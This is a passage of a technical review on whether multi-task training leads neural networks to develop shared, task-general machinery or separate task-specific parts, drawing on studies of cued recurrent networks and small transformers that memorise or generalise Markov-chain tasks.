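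In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis added a more direct reason, which is that agents in the real world often meet new problems, for which they can't have memorised an answer. Developers create a similar pressure when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this point. It also matches the camp team's remedy for fine-tuning to one switch, which was to never repeat a goal. But a new document need not contain a new task. A dedicated translation part would handle thousands of different French translations. The pressure Ruthenis describes favours task-general machinery only if the tasks, or their combinations, keep being new.

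### Does training favour compact solutions?

Ivan Vendrov, who had argued against the emergence of inner search, found the points about heuristics persuasive but rejected the compactness argument. Vendrov commented that large networks' ability to generalise is usually explained by gradient descent with weight decay finding weights with a small sum of squares, which is different from having a short description. In the small example above, a mixture of three weights has the lowest sum of squares, although the rule with one weight is simpler to describe.

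Vendrov also proposed compression as a test. If most of GPT-3's parameters were free to vary, the model should be compressible to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In 2022, Vendrov put the practical limit at about a factor of two before performance fell sharply. Most of the parameters would then be essential, which one would not expect of a compact solution.

Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of ten was too strict a requirement. If half of the directions in which the weights can move leave the loss unchanged, the solution already occupies a very large region. Those directions also don't have to line up with individual parameters. Moving thousands of weights together may be harmless even though deleting any one of them is not, so compressibility is a poor measure of how freely the weights can move without changing the loss.

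Bushnaq also suggested that small weights and simple solutions may be more closely related than Vendrov supposed. Around a minimum, the loss rises more slowly if the network computes fewer independent features, or smaller ones. Such a minimum is broader and takes up more of the space of possible weights. Penalising the exchange of information between parts of a network should push in the same direction. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two kinds of simplicity would be decisive, but Bushnaq had only partial mathematics for it at the time. The argument also doesn't clearly favour sharing, because Bushnaq's group had found that modular solutions tend to have broader minima, and modular solutions can include separate parts for separate tasks.

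Bushnaq later developed the idea in Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, written at a company that studies the internals of neural networks. It measures the description length of a solution by volume:

description length = log₂(volume of all allowed weights / volume of weights that give nearly the same outputs).

A solution has a description length of 10 bits if 1 in 1,024 settings of the weights behaves like it. An ideal Bayesian learner keeps every setting in proportion to how well it has predicted so far. The learner's total prediction error is at most the error of any chosen solution plus that solution's description length and a small tolerance. The learner therefore does well quickly if a good solution with a short description exists.

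In the cue example, suppose each weight could lie anywhere from −2 to 2 and must be within 0.1 of its target. The acceptable interval is a twentieth of the range, so specifying one weight takes 4.3 bits. The shared rule needs one weight, while the separate solution needs two, or 8.6 bits. With a thousand such tasks, the separate solution would need about 4,300 bits and the shared one still only 4.3. The shared solution needs fewer bits only because one rule covers every task, so this advantage disappears when the tasks have nothing in common.

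Even so, *From SLT to AIT* does not answer a good part of Vendrov's objection. The result applies to an ideal learner, not to gradient descent, and volume depends on the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks some neural network architectures probably do not favour solutions with short programs in the way a general-purpose computer does. Whether transformers favour them in that way is an open question, even when they write out intermediate steps.

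Writing out steps weakens another of Vendrov's points, that search by repeated subproblems suits recurrent networks (which feed their results back into themselves) better than transformers. A transformer that writes its intermediate results as text can read them again, so it can apply the same machinery to one subproblem after another. But it has a fixed number of layers for computing each token, and general machinery that works out an answer step by step may use those layers less efficiently than a specialised shortcut would.

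### The case for separate parts

The main argument for task-specific parts is that tasks using the same components can interfere with each other. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) describe two forms of this interference in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. The first occurs during processing. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, attribute motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons carry all this information at once, the different codes may interfere with one another. The second occurs during learning, when an update that improves one ability disturbs weights that another ability depends on. Allocating different neurons to different kinds of computation would protect against both.

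In the example with two losses, the tasks interfere with each other during learning. At t = 0, task A's slope is −1 and task B's is +1, so any step that helps one task harms the other by as much. Adding the cue removes this conflict because both tasks then have the same slope, w − 1. Stating the task in the input can therefore eliminate interference without separate parts for each task, if a shared rule fits both. When task B required −3 and the rule had only one weight, the conflict remained, and separate weights did better.

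Mixed batches also weaken the part of the argument about learning. Networks lose old abilities most severely when they train on one task and then on another, with no further examples of the first. In next-token training, nearly every update includes examples of earlier tasks. Tasks that require incompatible changes can still slow learning, but the averaged update no longer overwrites one task merely because another came later.

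The benefit of separate modules also depends on how many independent dimensions a network's internal representations have. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) compared a modular network with a single undivided one. Both learned task A, then task B, and then returned to A. The modular network stayed accurate throughout. The undivided one did worse on its return to A, most visibly when the tasks were very different and the representations had few independent dimensions. With more dimensions, the architecture made little difference.

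Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, reached a related conclusion for behaviour that depends on context, which is similar to having the task signalled. Groups of specialised neurons emerged in their networks without any restriction on the wiring, but only when the input was low-dimensional (it varied in few independent ways). With richer input, the network plausibly doesn't need these groups because the input already separates the relevant patterns.

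It isn't clear which condition describes a language model. Its residual stream holds thousands of numbers at each position, which suggests plenty of room, but those numbers must serve many different tasks, often several at once. The interference argument looks strongest when a model must run very different computations on the same text, and weakest when the tasks never occur together.

### What would count as evidence for each side

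Because the layouts can produce the same outputs on training tasks, researchers have to look inside a network, intervene on it or test it on new tasks. The two cases lead to different expectations:

| Test | If machinery is shared | If parts are task-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a component | Many tasks that need the same operation get worse | One task or family of tasks gets worse |
| Change only the internal signal for the task | The same components carry out the new task | Different components take over |
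| Train on more related tasks | The number of important components levels off | The number keeps growing |
| Combine familiar pieces in an untrained task | The network often succeeds | The network usually fails |

Disabling a component that handles basic grammar would harm nearly every text task, but that wouldn't show that the tasks share a way of reasoning, only that they share grammar. A component may also matter for two tasks while doing something different in each. Evidence of shared machinery is therefore stronger when researchers can identify what a component does and show that it does the same thing across tasks.

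If the layout changes with the random starting weights or their scale while the tasks stay the same, that would support the remaining possibility, that training on many tasks favours neither shared machinery nor task-specific parts. Finding one layout in a finished model doesn't establish that changing tasks produced it. To test that, researchers need to vary the number or variety of tasks while keeping the architecture, penalties and amount of training the same.

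Two tasks may use the same neurons without using the same machinery, so single neurons can also be the wrong unit to examine. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examined networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, including a pair with no computations in common. In one type of network, only 30% of the neurons specialised in either task of that pair, and most contributed similarly to both. Yet the two tasks separated clearly into different subspaces (sets of weighted combinations of neurons).

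## Recurrent networks trained on twenty tasks with a task cue

A recurrent network processes its input in small time steps, and the activity of its neurons at each step depends on the current input and on their activity one step earlier. The network can therefore retain information, such as the position of a light that has gone out. Neuroscientists train these networks on tasks normally given to laboratory monkeys. Training one network on many such tasks, with a single loss and an input that identifies the task, is about the simplest controlled version of a signalled goal change.

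### One network, twenty rules

Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks of 256 recurrent neurons on 20 tasks. Each stimulus has a direction on a circle, and the network usually has to wait for a signal before responding with a direction. In the Go task the correct response is the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti task it is the opposite direction. In decision tasks, the network receives two stimuli and has to choose the stronger. In delayed versions, a stimulus disappears early, so the network has to remember it. In matching tasks, the network has to judge whether two successive stimuli have the same direction or belong to the same category.

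Twenty further inputs, one for each task, make up the rule input. The current task's input is set to 1 and the others to 0 for the whole trial. Yang and colleagues shuffled the tasks during training and used 64 trials of a single task for each update, so the task could change from one update to the next.

A network given a task cue may not learn to use it. In two of the decision tasks, each stimulus has a strength in two "modalities" (comparable to motion and colour), and the cue specifies which one to judge by. A network that doesn't use the cue and adds the modalities together is right whenever they agree, which is half the time, and on about half of the other trials, giving 75% accuracy. Networks could get stuck at this strategy, so Yang and colleagues presented these two context tasks five times as often as the rest.

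### What the groups of neurons did

To find out which neurons mattered for which tasks, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied across the stimuli of a task. Call this TV(A) for task A. Two tasks can then be compared for each neuron with

FTV = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)),

which is 1 for a neuron that responds to stimuli only in task A, −1 for one that responds only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

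In an example network, the neurons fell into about 15 groups, and neurons in the same group had similar profiles across the 20 tasks. Disabling one group mainly harmed the Anti tasks. Two other groups each mattered for decisions about one modality, and another was active in both immediate and delayed decisions. The groups mostly served families of tasks that shared a step, rather than single tasks.

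The two context tasks show how such a circuit can work. One group of neurons handled modality 1, another handled modality 2, and a third was equally active in both tasks. Without the modality 1 group, the network failed the task that depended on modality 1 but could still do the others. Without the common group, it did worse on every decision task. The cue for judging by modality 2 inhibited the modality 1 group, and both modality groups fed into the common one. The circuit therefore combines task-specific filters with a shared decision stage, and the cue switches between the filters.

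Whether neurons formed groups depended heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear function that turns a neuron's summed input into its activity. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. When activity could grow without limit but never fall below zero, more than 80% of the networks had more than five groups. When the function levelled off, as tanh does, about 80% had two, the fewest the method could return. A penalty on absolute weights made much less difference, although Shi and colleagues had found that such a penalty strongly increased specialisation. The tasks and the main loss were the same throughout, so they can't alone have determined how the neurons were grouped.

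### Adding and subtracting cues

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the cues combined like instructions. Subtracting Go from delayed Go should leave something like "remember the direction first", and adding that to Anti should give delayed Anti. They set the delayed Go and Anti inputs to 1 and the Go input to −1, with delayed Anti's own cue off. The network did delayed Anti well, but it failed with several other combinations, such as Anti plus delayed Go without the subtraction.

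The same arithmetic failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned some relations between tasks and not others. Training had also included delayed Anti under its own cue, so the combination that worked was a new way to cue a task the network had already learned. A stricter experiment left delayed Anti out of the initial training. Networks that had learned Go, delayed Go and Anti could then learn it by changing only the connections from its cue.

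### One task after another

The results so far come from networks trained on shuffled tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained tasks one after another, with 400,000 trials for each stage, ordinary training tended to overwrite what the network had learned on earlier tasks. The network still received the cue for an old task, but the recurrent weights that task relied on had changed.

Yang and colleagues reduced the forgetting with an added penalty,

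c Σ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ̃ₖ)², with the sum running over weights.

Here θₖ is a weight's current value, θ̃ₖ is its value at the end of the previous task, Ωₖ is its estimated importance for earlier tasks, and c sets the penalty's overall strength. Networks with the penalty retained their early tasks better but learned the difficult context tasks much more slowly.

The penalty also made the neurons less specialised. Without it, they again split into groups that served one context task, the other, or both. With it, most served both tasks to a similar degree, as did neurons that other researchers had recorded in monkeys doing a similar pair of tasks. Both sets of networks learned in sequence but practised the two context tasks together, so the order of training can't explain the difference. Limiting how far the weights could move is the more likely cause, because networks with some weights permanently fixed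 showed the same mixture. This is nearly the reverse of the retina experiments, where repeated adaptation to a changing goal favoured separate parts.

In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) separated the effect of the cue from the effect of mixing tasks by training a recurrent network on 18 cued tasks in sequence. Under ordinary training, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. When they mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into the training, accuracy stayed at 95% or above on almost every task. The cue did not preserve the old skills without continued practice, which next-token training also provides.

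The network's internal activity changed even though its performance stayed good. After 17 further tasks, its activity during the first task correlated at only 0.59 with the original pattern. A map of which neurons do what may therefore go out of date while the network's behaviour hardly changes.

### Operations that several tasks reuse

Yang and colleagues showed that disabling a group harmed related tasks, but they did not show what the group computed. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined that computation in networks trained on 15 similar tasks. They divided each trial into periods with constant input, such as the stimulus, memory and response periods. For each period they looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that would not change as long as the input stayed the same.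 Nearby activity moves toward stable fixed points and away from unstable ones.

A ring of stable points can store a direction. Each point stands for one direction, and the network's activity settles at the matching point and stays there after the stimulus ends. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure and the activity around it a dynamical motif. Other motifs separate two categories or rotate stored activity until it affects the output.

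A network trained on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti must respond in the remembered direction in the first task and in the opposite direction in the second. During the stimulus, the task cue slightly shifts an unstable point, so the same stimulus pushes the activity to a different place in each task. From then on, the network uses the same ring in both tasks to remember the answer and to give it.

In the networks with 15 tasks, the cue also moved the activity to a region that depended on the task before the stimulus appeared. Activity for tasks with similar computations started close together, and the same stimulus then pushed it in similar directions.

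Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two tasks shared a fixed point by giving the trained network blends of the two cues, (1 − α) × cue A + α × cue B, and raising α from 0 to 1 in small steps. For two category tasks, the relevant fixed point moved smoothly from one position to the other and stayed unstable throughout. For two tasks with little in common, it jumped. A smooth path is good evidence that the tasks share a fixed point, but a jump is weaker evidence that they don't, because another route between the cues might be smooth.

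The reuse doesn't seem to come from a shortage of neurons, since networks nearly ten times as large, with no noise, still shared motifs. Even a network trained only on MemoryPro used one ring both to remember and to respond, so reuse can arise without a change of task. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that it comes from steps the tasks have in common, and that gradient descent may also contribute. The race between pathways described by Saxe and colleagues would be one way gradient descent could do so.

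### Specialised for an operation, shared between tasks

Yang and colleagues measured each neuron over whole trials and found groups that can look like evidence for task-specific parts. When Driscoll and colleagues measured each period of a trial separately, the groups mostly matched kinds of operation. In DelayAnti, one of the tasks that illustrate the difference, the stimulus stays visible, so the network has nothing to remember.

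| Operation | DelayAnti | MemoryPro | MemoryAnti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the direction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer from memory | No | Yes | Yes |

If each row has its own group of neurons, disabling one group harms two tasks and spares the third, so that group is both a module and shared between tasks. Driscoll and colleagues found this pattern. Disabling a group involved in delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, activity during the stimulus barely changed, but the ring no longer rotated to drive the output.

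The network did use a separate pattern of activity for one period in each of three tasks, an immediate Anti response task and two matching tasks. Each of these periods resembled no other. The same training therefore produced shared machinery for steps that tasks had in common and task-specific parts for steps they did not.

The work of Driscoll and colleagues also helps explain the odd effect of the activation function. Operations that might interfere with each other work best when they use perpendicular directions of activity. With two neurons, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, yet each pattern uses both neurons. If activity can't be negative, a sum like this is zero only when every product in it is zero, so no neuron can be active in both patterns. Networks with non-negative activity therefore tend to put separate operations in separate neurons,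 while tanh networks can keep operations perpendicular even when they share neurons.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* confirmed this by ablation on its two unrelated tasks, Anti and a decision task. An ablation scored higher the more it harmed the task it targeted and spared the other. In a tanh network, disabling the neurons that seemed most specialised scored 0.00. Disabling learned combinations of neurons scored 0.37 when the combinations had to be perpendicular and 0.47 when they did not. In a non-negative network, disabling single neurons was enough to score 0.59. Yang's two-group networks may therefore have been about as modular in their operations as the others.

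### A new task for a trained network

If the operations are reusable, a trained network should be able to learn a new combination of them without changing the operations themselves. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze the recurrent weights and adjusted only the connections from one new cue. The networks learned MemoryAnti quickly. Training first on only DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which together cover both rows of the table, worked about as well as training first on all the other tasks.

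Networks trained on MemoryPro and DelayPro, which had never learned to reverse a direction, did much worse, though some still learned MemoryAnti slowly. Those networks reused their memory ring, but the new cue had to make them process the stimulus in an unfamiliar way. These results are stronger evidence for shared machinery than overlapping activity would be, because the networks had to perform the new task with frozen weights.

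Ordinary training on a sequence of cued tasks doesn't reliably preserve such pieces. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built reuse into the design of their model. One system inferred the current period of the trial, and a recurrent network had a separate set of weights for each kind of period. The network learned six tasks in sequence without serious forgetting, whereas a standard recurrent network with a task cue forgot earlier tasks. On a new combination of familiar periods, it reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials, while the alternatives reached 53 to 64% after 512 trials. The system still received the task label and had to infer only the current period.

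### When networks share and when they separate

Later studies broadly agree that how much machinery tasks share depends on what the tasks require. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analysed 20 networks trained on five choice tasks at once and found that four of the tasks used largely overlapping directions of activity, with their cues becoming mostly redundant. The fifth task, which needed memory because it presented its options in sequence, used a nearly perpendicular set of directions and continued to depend on its cue.

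In *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, Hazelden (2026) checked the motifs another way, by calculating how a small disturbance at one moment would spread through the network's later activity. Disturbances tended to spread in similar ways during task periods with the same known motif. A randomly chosen pair of periods with a common motif ranked as more similar than a pair without one about 93% of the time. However, the organisation varied between trained models, so a single network is a poor guide to the finer divisions. Memory for a direction and the integration of stimuli were among the most stable features.

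The variety of inputs matters too. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory in which the separation of two variables depends on whether each can take its full range of values whatever the value of the other, even if the two are correlated. If so, the same operations could be mixed or separate depending on which combinations occur in the data. Johnston and Fusi found specialised neurons only with low-dimensional input, and they describe separation in perpendicular directions as a less visible form of modularity.

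### How far cued tasks resemble prompts

These experiments are the most direct evidence so far that one network trained on one loss can develop reusable operations and select them with a cue. But the researchers chose tasks that share steps such as remembering, reversing and comparing, so the networks had plenty to reuse. The networks also had few inputs and learned at most 20 tasks. As in Saxe and colleagues' networks, the tasks probably overlapped more than language tasks do, and the network did not have to infer which task to perform.

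The comparison also leaves unclear how much task variety a network needs before it stops storing separate solutions. Yang and colleagues varied the activation function, architecture and penalties, and Driscoll and colleagues varied the size and noise as well, but neither group increased the number of tasks step by step.

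## Small transformers trained on few or many tasks

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a pool of linear regression problems and varied the size of the pool. Each training sequence held worked examples of one problem, and the transformer had to predict the next answer. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) recount in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that transformers trained on a small pool could solve only the problems in it. Transformers trained on more than a certain number of problems could also solve new ones from the examples in the sequence.

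Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, varied task diversity, K, which is the number of different tasks in the training data. They used a transformer small enough that they could trace the circuit behind each behaviour, meaning the few components that cause it.

### A Markov chain as a task

A Markov chain generates a sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Suppose there are two states, A and B. A "switching" chain moves to the other state with probability 0.9, while a "sticky" chain stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The switching chain tends to produce sequences like ABABABA, and the sticky one sequences like AAAABBB. Both spend half their time in each state on average, so they can be distinguished only by how often neighbouring states match.

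Gibson and colleagues used ten-state Markov chains, each defined by a table of 100 transition probabilities. They generated K tables at random and kept them fixed. For each training sequence, a program picked one of the K chains and ran it for 256 steps, and the transformer learned to predict every next state. The sequences weren't labelled by chain, so the transformer had to infer its task from the sequence. The tables were independent of one another, so the tasks had nothing in common except that they were all ten-state Markov chains.

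The transformer had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP block, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Gibson and colleagues trained each version for a million updates on between 8 and 1,024 chains, and also tested them on chains outside the training set.

### Four ways to predict the next state

Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer with four ideal predictors. Two predict using only counts from the sequence so far. The other two store the K training chains, infer which one is probably generating the sequence, and predict with its transition probabilities. Each approach has one version that uses the frequencies of single states and one that uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs.

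Suppose the switching chain has produced ABABABA so far, and the memorising predictors cover only the switching and sticky chains. The true probability that B comes next is 0.9.

| Predictor | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency counter | B is 3 of the 7 states: (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) | 0.44 |
| Pair counter | B followed A 3 times out of 3: (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Frequency memoriser | The frequencies fit both chains equally: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 | 0.50 |
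| Pair memoriser | Six switches in a row are about 530,000 times likelier under the switching chain | 0.90 |

The counters add 1 for each possible state so that a short sequence doesn't produce probabilities of 0 or 1.

The pair memoriser gets close to the right answer sooner because it only has to choose between known chains. After AB, it gives A a probability of 0.82, while the pair counter, which has not yet seen anything follow B, gives 0.5. But if the sequence comes from a new chain that switches with probability 0.6, the pair memoriser settles on the switching chain and keeps predicting a switch with probability 0.9 however long the sequence gets, while the pair counter approaches 0.6.

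A model can learn a memorising solution, which identifies the training task and retrieves its stored rule, or a generalising solution, which computes the rule from the context and also works for tasks never seen in training.

### What the transformer learned

At almost every value of K, the transformer started as a frequency counter. With fewer than about 94 chains, it next became a frequency memoriser and then gradually a pair memoriser. It predicted the training chains well but new chains badly.

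When trained on more than about 94 chains, the transformer jumped from counting single states to counting pairs, and then predicted new chains about as well as any predictor could without knowing them in advance. If the number of chains was not far above 94, further training turned the transformer into a pair memoriser, and its predictions for new chains got worse. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains it would remain a pair counter indefinitely.

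They call the four behaviours phases because each fills a connected region on a chart of K against training time. The same phases appeared when they changed many details of the architecture and the data. A one-layer transformer never reached either of the phases that use pairs.

### The memorising circuit

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how far the predictions moved. They then kept only the connections that mattered and checked that the reduced network still behaved in much the same way. In the pair-memorising phase, the circuit works in four steps:

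1. The attention head in layer 1 copies the previous state to each position, so that every position holds a pair of neighbouring states.
2. The MLP block in layer 1 converts each pair into a code.
3. The attention head in layer 2 averages these codes over the whole sequence.
4. The MLP block in layer 2 combines the average with the current state and outputs the stored probabilities for the next state.

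In symbols, if λ is the code for a pair,

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous state, state), and prediction = ψ(current state, φ),

where the sum runs over the n positions so far and ψ is the calculation in the last MLP block.

The code in step 2 has to be nonlinear. If it were a code for the previous state plus a code for the current one, its average would depend only on how often each state occurs, and would be the same for the switching and sticky chains. A suitable code could be +1 for a switch and −1 for a repeat, which averages 0.8 for the switching chain and −0.8 for the sticky one.

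The average φ is a task vector, an internal activation that carries the inferred task and makes the model do that task when researchers insert it elsewhere. To test this, Gibson and colleagues took φ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the transformer processed a sequence from another chain. The transformer still tracked the current state of the sequence it was processing, but it predicted using the transition probabilities of the chain that φ came from. They also found that φ mainly encodes which chain probably generated the sequence, not the pair frequencies.

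The simple account holds best when the number of chains, K, is small. With 64 or 128 chains, the reduced circuit performed poorly and restoring a few connections helped only a little, although inserting task vectors still worked.

### The generalising circuit

In the pair-counting phase, the transformer uses an induction head, a pair of attention steps that researchers first found in large language models. The layer 1 head again copies the previous state to each position, so in ABABABA, each B position also holds the A that came before it.

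At the final A, the layer 2 head attends mostly to the positions whose record matches the current state, which are the three Bs. It averages the states at those positions to get the fraction of times each state followed A. The last MLP block turns these fractions into a prediction. In the trained transformer, the signals also passed through the layer 1 MLP block, which an induction head doesn't strictly need.

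The weights of this circuit contain no information about any particular chain, so it is a clear case of task-general machinery.

The jump to pair counting is abrupt because copying the previous state and matching it are nearly useless without each other. The improvement from a little of both is roughly proportional to the product of their strengths, so when both are zero, raising only one achieves nothing. In a simplified network with eight main parameters, Gibson and colleagues showed that weak regularities in the data get training past this point. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so attending to the previous state helps a little by itself. When they removed this regularity, attention to the previous state at first grew with the square of training time rather than linearly, as their theory predicted.

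### A race between circuits at 94 chains

Learning the induction head takes about the same number of updates regardless of the number of chains, K, but memorising takes longer as K grows. Gibson and colleagues argue that the lower threshold is where the two take equally long.

A lead matters because the circuits contribute to the same prediction. Suppose the probability that the network gives to the correct next state is

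p = θ · p(generalising circuit) + (1 − θ) · p(memorising circuit).

Training raises θ whenever the generalising circuit gives the correct state a higher probability than the memorising circuit does. Each circuit's learning signal also scales with its share, which is θ for the generalising circuit and 1 − θ for the memorising one. At θ = 0.9, the memorising circuit's signal is multiplied by 0.1. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

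Runs close to the threshold fit this account. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 transformers on 94 chains, starting each from different random weights. Each model either developed an induction head early or never developed one during the run.

Two interventions strengthen the case. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of attention to the previous state by a factor of ten, the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead gave the last MLP block the true identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing a circuit's learning doesn't change what the network can represent, so limited capacity can't explain the first result.

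The second intervention, naming the task, is also relevant to signalled goal changes. It favoured stored rules up to roughly 900 chains. The cued networks in earlier sections still shared much of their machinery, probably because their tasks, unlike these chains, had steps in common.

### A storage limit near 7,000 chains

A memorising solution has to store every chain in the transformer's weights. Each chain has ten rows of ten probabilities, and each row must add up to 1, so a chain has 90 free numbers, nine per row. For 7,000 chains, that makes 630,000 numbers. Based on the layer sizes that Gibson and colleagues give, the transformer has about 91,000 weights, so it would need to store about seven numbers per weight.

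This count doesn't predict the threshold, because a rough copy of a chain can beat pair counting. But it shows how differently the two thresholds arise. At the lower one, 94 chains amount to 8,460 numbers, less than a tenth of the number of weights.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the transformer took to go from pair counting to a training loss that only memorising can achieve. This time rose increasingly steeply with K, and they fitted a curve roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², which becomes infinite at 7,000 chains. They also estimated the fraction of chains that each transformer would eventually memorise, which shrank as K rose beyond about 256. A straight line through those estimates reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The agreement is reasonable for two extrapolations, but the threshold could well be off by a few thousand.

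To find what sets the limit, the researchers built a simpler network that receives the pairs directly, encodes them, averages the codes and decodes the result. The number of chains it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing a layer from the decoder cut the number of chains by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder made little difference. The main difficulty is therefore turning a task vector back into the right transition probabilities.

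The same stripped-down network could also generalise, so a task vector alone is not evidence that a network has memorised its tasks. When trained on very many chains, with a task vector of at least about 100 numbers (enough to hold a full transition table), the network learned to read the transition frequencies from the vector. It did nearly as well as pair counting, without an induction head. When trained on few chains, it memorised them even if the vector was large enough to hold the table.

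### Why generalisation can appear and then fade

Between the thresholds, the induction head forms first because it doesn't have to learn any particular chain. But the training loss measures predictions only on the K training chains, where pair memorising works better. Gibson and colleagues calculated that the pair memoriser comes close to its best performance after about 100 states. The pair counter needs about 10,000 to do comparably well, and the training sequences had only 256. As long as the network has room to store the chains, further training lowers the loss by replacing counting with memorising.

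*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives a similar contrast mathematically. With few tasks, the loss on new tasks rises during training even as the training loss falls, and with many tasks both fall steadily.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in three other settings. In the first, each task was an urn with fixed proportions of coloured balls, and the transformer predicted the next ball drawn. The second was linear regression, as in Raventós and colleagues, and the third was a classification problem in which the transformer labelled an item. In all three, training on more tasks favoured generalising, and for intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformer went back to memorising with longer training.

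Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Let N be the number of training steps, ΔL the amount by which memorising lowers the loss on the training tasks, and ΔC the penalty for its extra complexity. The balance between the solutions is then

ln(weight on memorising / weight on generalising) = γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − ΔC,

with γ and α fitted to each setting. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and measuring the size of the result. A memorising predictor's data include all K tasks, so its complexity grows with K. A generalising predictor's stays the same.

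Early in training N is small, the penalty dominates and the simpler solution prevails. The advantage in loss accumulates with training until it outweighs the penalty. The crossover comes when

N = (ΔC / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1 − α)).

If α were one half, doubling the penalty would make generalisation last four times as long. With three fitted constants per setting, the formula closely matched the transformers' predictions throughout training, including for values of K and N that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used in the fit. But the formula describes only behaviour, and the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how hard a rule is to build from attention heads and MLP blocks.

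Wurgaft and colleagues also saw a slow drift towards memorising, even at high task diversity. They therefore dispute a claim by Raventós and colleagues that a transformer trained on many tasks only ever moves closer to the generalising solution. Transformers with wider MLP blocks also memorised more tasks, which appeared in the fit as a smaller complexity penalty. A larger model trained for longer may therefore need a greater variety of tasks before it settles on general machinery.

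### Is the limit data or capacity?

Cagnetta and Christensen come to a stronger conclusion about fading. In their setting, each task is a topic with its own fixed word frequencies, and a document is a series of independent draws from one topic. Storing K topics over a vocabulary of V words means learning K(V − 1) free numbers, and an ideal learner's extra loss from not yet knowing them is about

K(V − 1) / (2 × number of training tokens).

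With 512 topics and a vocabulary of V = 32 words, a model must learn 15,872 numbers to describe the topics, and its extra loss falls to 0.05 nats after about 159,000 training tokens. Counting words in the current document requires learning a rule with only about V² = 1,024 numbers, however many topics there are. With many topics, the model therefore learns to count first, and counting fades once there are more training tokens than numbers describing the topics. Small transformers followed both predictions closely. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that counting inevitably fades as the training data grow, unless something limits the model's size or training.

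They also object to the word "memorising", because the model stores the topics rather than the training documents. Gibson and colleagues' transformer similarly stores chains rather than training sequences, and can recognise those chains in new sequences.

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) likewise attribute the transition to the amount of data per task, not to capacity. When they added tasks but kept the data per task fixed, the switch to generalising disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network 16 times wider only delayed the switch. However, scarce data can't easily explain the upper threshold in Gibson and colleagues' experiment. A million updates of 128 sequences would give each of 7,000 chains about 18,000 sequences, far more than it takes to estimate 90 numbers. The two findings are compatible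 if a network fails to memorise whenever it lacks enough data or enough capacity.

Architecture matters as well. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, compared two simple attention models on tasks that apply the same curve along a different direction in each task. A "kernel learner" expands every input into a large fixed set of nonlinear features before the attention step. A "feature learner" applies attention to the raw inputs and then learns the curve. With 24 training tasks and 1.2 million prompts, the errors were:

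| Model | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |

The kernel learner, with about 300 times as many parameters in its attention step, fitted the familiar tasks slightly better but did much worse on new ones. Adding training tasks removed its advantage on familiar tasks. With unlimited tasks and data, each model does equally well on familiar and new tasks.

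### Stored rules are not the same as separate parts

The memorising circuit uses the same steps for every chain to encode pairs, average them and decode the result, so memorising here does not mean that each chain has its own part. Only the last step has to contain information about individual chains, and Gibson and colleagues did not test whether each chain's information sits in its own neurons. Disabling the layer 2 head would probably harm performance on every chain.

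Past the lower threshold, more tasks favour machinery that computes the rule over machinery that looks it up. This supports the case for task-general components in next-token training, but only if the network learns the general rule before it has memorised the tasks and lacks the capacity, data or time to memorise them later. The results don't show that more tasks make a network more modular, since both circuits use the same few components.

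### Unequal and related tasks in web text

Unlike the chains, the tasks in web text vary in frequency and are related to each other. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied the case where some tasks are much more frequent than others. In their simplified model, every task needs a list of features of decreasing importance. A network that has room for N features learns the N with the highest task frequency × importance.

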